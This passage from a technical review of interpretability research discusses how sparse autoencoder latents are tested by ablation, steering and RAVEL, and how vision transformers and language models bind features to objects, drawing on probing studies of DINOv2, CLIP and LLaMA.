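Here c is a strength the researcher chooses. If dᵢ represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should start writing about the bridge. A fair test also tries random directions of the same length, since any large enough change to the activations will disturb a network.

Both tests can mislead. If a later neuron fires when either of two latents is active, and both are active, removing just one won't stop the neuron from firing, even though the network uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a general problem in large networks, where other pathways can compensate for what researchers remove. It also cites interventions that worked by activating a different pathway from the one under study. Strong steering can push an activation far outside its normal range, so the result may show what the network *can* do with a direction rather than what it ordinarily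 does.

Korznikov and colleagues included a more demanding causal test, called RAVEL, which measures whether an edit can change one fact without changing others. While the network processes the word "Paris", the researchers replace some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still write that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others.

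| Dictionary | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Directions near random | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Random directions | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The layer 12 result is fairly strong evidence that trained latents can separate a city's country from its language in a way that affects what the model writes. Random directions did little better than no edit, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the random versions as competitive. The main challenge comes from the near-random directions, which did as well as the trained ones. The test is barely informative at layer 19, where even the fully trained dictionary scored about as well as no edit. Because the mask can select many latents at once, the success at layer 12 is evidence about a group of latents rather than each one in it.

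Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods at steering. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, which is subtitled "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Researchers can find a steering direction without a dictionary by averaging the activations for texts with a concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. They then push the network's activations along the difference. This method uses labelled examples, so its better results don't prove that latents are artefacts, just as the better results of ordinary probes didn't. But they do remove one argument for latents, because if latents were the network's own controls, one might expect them to steer better than a difference between two averages.

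In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) propose a stricter comparison for specific tasks. They build a dictionary from concepts known to matter for the task and judge the autoencoder's dictionary against it.

### Why an effect doesn't make a unit

Even a latent with a large and sensible effect may not be a single unit in the network. Suppose a network represents "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and one later neuron reads the first number while another reads the second. An autoencoder has merged the two into a "blue square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71). For a blue square, the activation is (1, 1) and the latent's value is 1.41. Ablating the latent subtracts (1, 1), so the model stops mentioning both the colour and the shape. Steering with it makes the model write about blue squares.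 Both results match the label, although no part of this network uses "blue square" as a single unit.

The tests work because the merged direction overlaps with two directions that the network does use. Any direction that overlaps with one the later layers use will have some effect, which is also why near-random directions can support good edits. Li's comparison of ablations across training runs is stricter because it requires an independently trained latent to have the same effect, but a merged latent could still pass if both runs merged the same pair of directions.

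Researchers could remove "blue" and "square" separately, then together, and compare the effects. If the two separate effects add up to the joint effect, the researchers have no reason to treat "blue square" as a unit. If the sum differs from the joint effect, a later neuron may respond only when both are present. For example, ReLU(blue + square − 1) is 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything that is only blue or only square. In that case, the network computes "blue square" after the layer under study, and blue and square are still separate in that layer.

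The essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help describe how activations are distributed, while features of the model are what the network's own computations use. An autoencoder that sees only one layer's activations optimises for the first kind, so the units it finds may not be ones the network uses. A reply in the essay's discussion acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive, and the two kinds of feature may often coincide. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines an atom as a direction with a specific function in the model, which excludes directions that only help describe the activations.

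Under that definition, researchers should look at the layers that read the activation. But different neurons in those layers may use different units. One might respond to blue whatever the shape, while another responds to the particular mixture that stands for blue squares. The list of six colours and shapes would then describe the first neuron's input, the list of nine combinations would describe the second's, and the network would be using both.

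## Do pretrained networks keep individual objects apart without slots?

A list of active features is the same for a red cube beside a blue ball, a blue cube beside a red ball, and two red cubes beside a blue ball. The list doesn't show which colour goes with which shape or how many cubes there are. Psychologists call this the *binding problem*. Slots solve it by design. Most widely used networks have no slots but may have learned to bind features anyway.

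### How much does a list of features leave out?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F has an entry for each feature, such as red or cube, and the object code O has an entry for each possible object, such as red cube. If Z is the network's representation of the scene, its binding information beyond the features is

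I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose every picture shows either a red cube and a blue ball or a blue cube and a red ball, with equal probability. F is the same for all the pictures, so it takes one more bit to specify which pairing a picture shows. A network has solved the binding problem for these pictures if Z contains that bit.

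Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large on pictures of 18 objects, each with a different combination of colour and shape. DINOv2 computes an activation for every patch and a summary vector for the whole image. From the summary vector, a small neural network recovered 42.4% of the binding information beyond the features, and a linear probe recovered only 0.8%. A probe that could choose which patches to read recovered 94.1%. (If we don't subtract the information about features, the neural network's figure is 48.5% and the patch-reading probe's is 92.2%.)

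The objects in these pictures never overlapped, so a probe for red cubes only had to find a patch whose activation contained both red and cube. The network may therefore keep the objects apart largely by location, and a single vector for the whole picture loses much of that information. The object code also records which kinds of object are present without counting them, so its entry for "red cube" is 1 whether the picture contains one red cube or five. Huang and colleagues assume that no two objects have exactly the same features, and suggest using location to distinguish objects that otherwise match.

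### Do two patches belong to the same object?

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether *vision transformers* represent which parts of an image belong to the same object. These networks cut an image into square patches and use attention to pass information between them. The researchers trained probes on the activations x and y of two patches from the same image to predict whether both patches belong to one object. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

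They compared several kinds of probe:

- The *linear* probe computes σ(w · x + w · y + b), so it scores each patch separately and adds the scores.
- The *quadratic* probe computes σ(xᵀWy + b). It multiplies each number in x by each number in y and adds up the products, weighted by the matrix W. A *diagonal* version multiplies only numbers in the same position.
- The *identity* probe turns each patch into a list of probabilities, one for each of a fixed set of object labels. Its score is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, where p and q are the two patches' probabilities. A *class* probe does the same with general labels such as "car".

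In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. The table shows its accuracy at the best layer of each network:

| Network | What it learned to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | match different views of an image | 86.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | the same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Large | the same | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | the same | 88.8% |
| Supervised ViT-L | name the main object | 84.2% |
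| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried a simple rule that calls two patches the same object when their vectors are close enough, which was right 77.2% of the time. MAE's probe did slightly worse than this rule. DINOv2-Large's probe beat it by about 13 points, compared with about 18 points over always answering "different". MAE is also a vision transformer, so Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding through particular kinds of training.

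The linear probe's poor results are weak evidence about how the network stores objects, because a linear probe can fail even when the network separates them clearly. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 on every patch of the left ball and −1 on every patch of the right ball. The numbers for two patches add up to 2 or −2 if the patches are from the same ball, and to 0 if they are from different balls. No single threshold puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other, so a linear probe fails. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for the same ball and −1 for different balls, so a quadratic probe gets every pair right.

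### Separate items or relations?

The identity probe is more relevant to counting. If the network numbered its objects, as if it had slots, a probe could read the numbers for two patches and check whether they matched. Li and colleagues think this works less well than comparing the patches directly because it forces a continuous representation into discrete labels. For example, if the probe assigns two identical patches the same probabilities, 0.6 for one label and 0.4 for another, it puts the probability that they belong to the same object at only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

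The result suggests that the network represents objects through relations between patches more than as items on a list, but the evidence is weak, partly because the identity probe has a harder task. A label such as "object 3" has meaning only within one image, so training has to match labels to objects afresh each time, while the same weights have to assign the labels in every image. The quadratic probe also still relies on something stored at each patch. Since xᵀWy equals (W₁x) · (W₂y) for suitable matrices W₁ and W₂, the probe in effect extracts a *binding vector* from each patch and compares the vectors.

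Relations like these needn't yield a definite number of objects. Suppose three patches have binding vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and two patches match, meaning they count as the same object, if the angle between their vectors is below 60 degrees. The patch at 40 degrees matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. Grouping patches that are connected through a chain of matches gives one object, while requiring every pair of patches in an object to match gives two. This doesn't meet Frege's condition, because the boundaries between objects depend on the counting rule rather than on the concept.

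### Two identical cars

Li and colleagues also made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it mostly grouped patches from the same individual object, and in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one.

Li and colleagues prove that attention gives two identical patches identical outputs unless the network also receives their positions. The network must therefore use position to separate the identical cars at first. They also found that patches' coordinates became harder to decode in the late layers, where its representations of the cars merged.

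Li and colleagues also tested four identical cars, subtracting the activation at each patch of one car from the activation at the matching patch of another. When plotted in three dimensions, the differences formed a separate cluster for each car. They take this as evidence that object identity occupies few dimensions. But every patch of one car is shifted by the same amount from its match on the other, so a representation of position alone could produce the same clusters.

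In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found that the signal depends partly on continuous outlines. They trained quadratic probes on images of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches to break up the blobs' edges. Accuracy was usually lower for the broken blobs, but it stayed far above the 50.1% a probe would get by always giving the more common answer.

Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the parts of the network that produce this signal. Vision transformers pass information between patches through many attention *heads*, and some heads attended much more to a neighbouring patch when a curve continued into it than when the researchers had rotated that patch. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often lowered the probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for broken ones, so these heads seem to help build the signal.

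### What happens when the signal is scrambled?

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the signal. They used their probe to extract the binding part of each patch's activation in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then trained new classifiers to divide the image by class (all cars together) or by individual object (each car separately). The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions. The last column is the loss that DINO was trained to reduce.

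| Share of patches shuffled | Overlap, by class | Overlap, by object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Shuffling reduced the score for individual objects the most, as expected if the shuffled part represents them. In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues added the correct grouping to the activations by using the true outlines to give every patch of an object the same average binding part. This raised the score for individual objects only from 35.1% to 37.0%.

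Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the probe cleanly separates binding from other features and haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. The shuffled part of the activations may also contain position or texture, which would be useful for dividing up an image too. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part would help rule this out. They also report that the next layer's attention correlates with the binding signal, but the correlations in the middle layers were only 0.16 and 0.20.

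### Binding weakens with distance

Most pairs of patches from the same object are close together, so a probe can score well without linking the two ends of a bus. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability that a probe assigns to "same object" changes with distance. He used DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, and found that the results roughly followed

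P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches between two patches of the same object, λ is the distance over which the first term falls to about 37% of its value, and c is the level the probability approaches at long distances. For large objects in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 at distances of less than three patches to 0.60 at six to ten and 0.50 at 22 to 32. Smaller objects had similar values at the same distances. On COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP.

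The probe misses more connections within large objects because they contain more pairs of distant patches. Its accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of at least 64 patches.

The probability didn't fall to zero at long distances, which Singal attributes to a part of the signal that represents an object's class. Even at matched distances, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Comparing activations by cosine similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar-looking patches don't fully explain the probe's gap. The probe also grouped parts with wholes. It classified a patch on a mug's handle and one on the mug as the same object as often as it did two patches of the mug.

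Singal doesn't claim to know why binding weakens with distance. One possible cause is the probe's training data, in which patches of the same object were usually closer together than patches of different objects. A probe that can read position would learn to treat distance as evidence against a match, even if the network bound the whole object. The decay appeared with all three kinds of probe Singal tried, but all three were trained on data with this pattern.

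Whatever the cause, a count based on such a probe could be too high or too low. Suppose two patches count as linked when the probability is above 0.57. On the average figures for large objects, the front and back of a bus 20 patches long wouldn't be linked. If every pair of patches in an object must be linked, the bus would be counted as at least two objects. If a chain of links is enough, the bus would be counted as one object, but a row of parked cars may be too, because patches on neighbouring cars are close together and belong to the same class. The count would then depend partly on the cut-off and the rule for chains, much as it depends on the number of slots in object-centric learning. A handle wouldn't add to the count under either rule, although someone listing parts would want it to.

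### How language models keep pairs together

Language models have a binding problem too. After reading that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital, a model has to connect Bob with Bangkok and not with Paris. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark the two members of each pair with matching *binding vectors*. If person e and country a form pair number k, their activations are

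f(e) + b(k) and g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) represents the person, g(a) represents the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the binding vectors, which depend only on the pair's number, k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose binding vector matches his.

They tested this on LLaMA 30B by estimating the difference between c(1) and c(2) from many texts and using it to swap the two countries' binding vectors. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as it should if the model now connected Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's vectors instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, so the changes hadn't simply damaged the model. Using random vectors in the same way made almost no difference.

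This causal evidence is stronger than the evidence for image networks, but it doesn't show that language models have a fixed set of numbered places. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of binding vectors also worked as binding vectors, and that the model had more trouble telling pairs apart when their vectors were close together. The vectors lie in a continuous space, so the number of pairs a model can keep apart depends on how finely it can distinguish the vectors.

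Later work found that models also use other ways to connect pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them by copying the activation at the last token from one text into another. Suppose the original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After the copying, the model's answer depends on what the activation carries:

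- A *positional* signal means "the second pair", so the answer is jam.
- A *lexical* signal means "whatever goes with Ann", so the answer is ale.
- A *reflexive* signal points directly to "pie", so the answer is pie.

This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the text listed 20 groups of entities, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. It explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal was spread over several neighbouring groups. A combination of all three mechanisms predicted the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate signals for order and word identity in the part of attention that matches a question to earlier text.

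Blurred positional signals are a particular problem for counting. If the signals for the ninth and tenth groups overlap, the model may still answer a question about either group by recognising a name, but the positional signal doesn't separate all twenty items.

Whether binding develops seems to depend heavily on the training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to continue sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB, where A and B were arbitrary tokens. They then edited the activations to exchange the role of A for that of B and checked whether the answer switched to the other pattern. It almost never switched in models trained on 200 examples, but always did in models trained on 100,000.

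When each token had appeared in only one role, the models answered almost perfectly on similar data, but the edit had almost no effect. The models had apparently memorised each token's role, so correct answers alone don't show that a model binds tokens to roles. Li and Webb found that even simple networks without attention could learn the pattern in a way that made the edit effective. They report that data diversity had similar effects in a task where models had to connect entities with attributes.

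### What do sparse autoencoders find in an image?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes and reconstructs each image patch separately, so it makes little use of any information the network has about which patches belong together. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) proves that shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the loss, as long as each patch keeps its latents. In probabilistic terms, the training treats the latents active on one patch as independent of those active on its neighbours.

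In real images, neighbouring patches often show the same thing, such as grass. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predicted its DINOv2 activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image did.

Suppose two latents, A and B, reconstruct grass equally well, and a lawn covers a row of six patches. An ordinary autoencoder has the same loss whether it uses AAAAAA or ABABAB, even though ABABAB makes one lawn look like a mixture of two concepts. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this equal loss is one reason latents in image networks often have holes in the middle of an object or share a region with several other latents.

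Their *spatial SAE* divides each patch's latent values into a smooth part s and a local part r. The loss includes a penalty for differences between neighbouring patches i and j:

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

If every active latent has a value of 1, the changes add up to 0 for AAAAAA and 10 for ABABAB, because two latents change at each of the five borders. The local part represents edges and small objects, so its penalty favours differences between neighbours instead. The encoder estimates the smooth part of a patch using only the surrounding patches, then uses the local part to represent the rest.

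On artificial data with known concepts, the spatial version recovered the concepts better than an ordinary autoencoder in 288 of 300 settings, on average across four types of autoencoder. Its reconstructions were worse in every setting for ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, but better in every setting for JumpReLU. Mencattini and colleagues deliberately didn't generate the data from the exact model behind their method, but the data did combine smooth and local parts, which probably helped the spatial version.

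One test on DINOv2 activations from ADE20K compared the best single latent for each labelled class with a linear probe for that class. With TopK, the latent reached 65.4% of the probe's F1 score in the spatial version and 57.5% in the ordinary one. This is better evidence for the spatial version than its smoother maps are, because its training directly rewards smoothness. However, the spatial version reconstructed the activations less well, especially their fine detail.

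With less fragmentation, the latents would match visual concepts more closely, but those concepts would still be kinds of things rather than individual objects. If two sheep stand side by side, the smoothness penalty is lowest when the same latents are active across both. A spatial SAE could therefore give a cleaner map of "sheep" without making the two animals easier to count.

A sparse autoencoder might find binding vectors, since they are directions in activation space, but researchers could easily overlook them. For example, a latent for the second person or thing mentioned in a text would fire on "Bob" in one passage and "basket" in another, so anyone trying to name it by a shared topic would find none.
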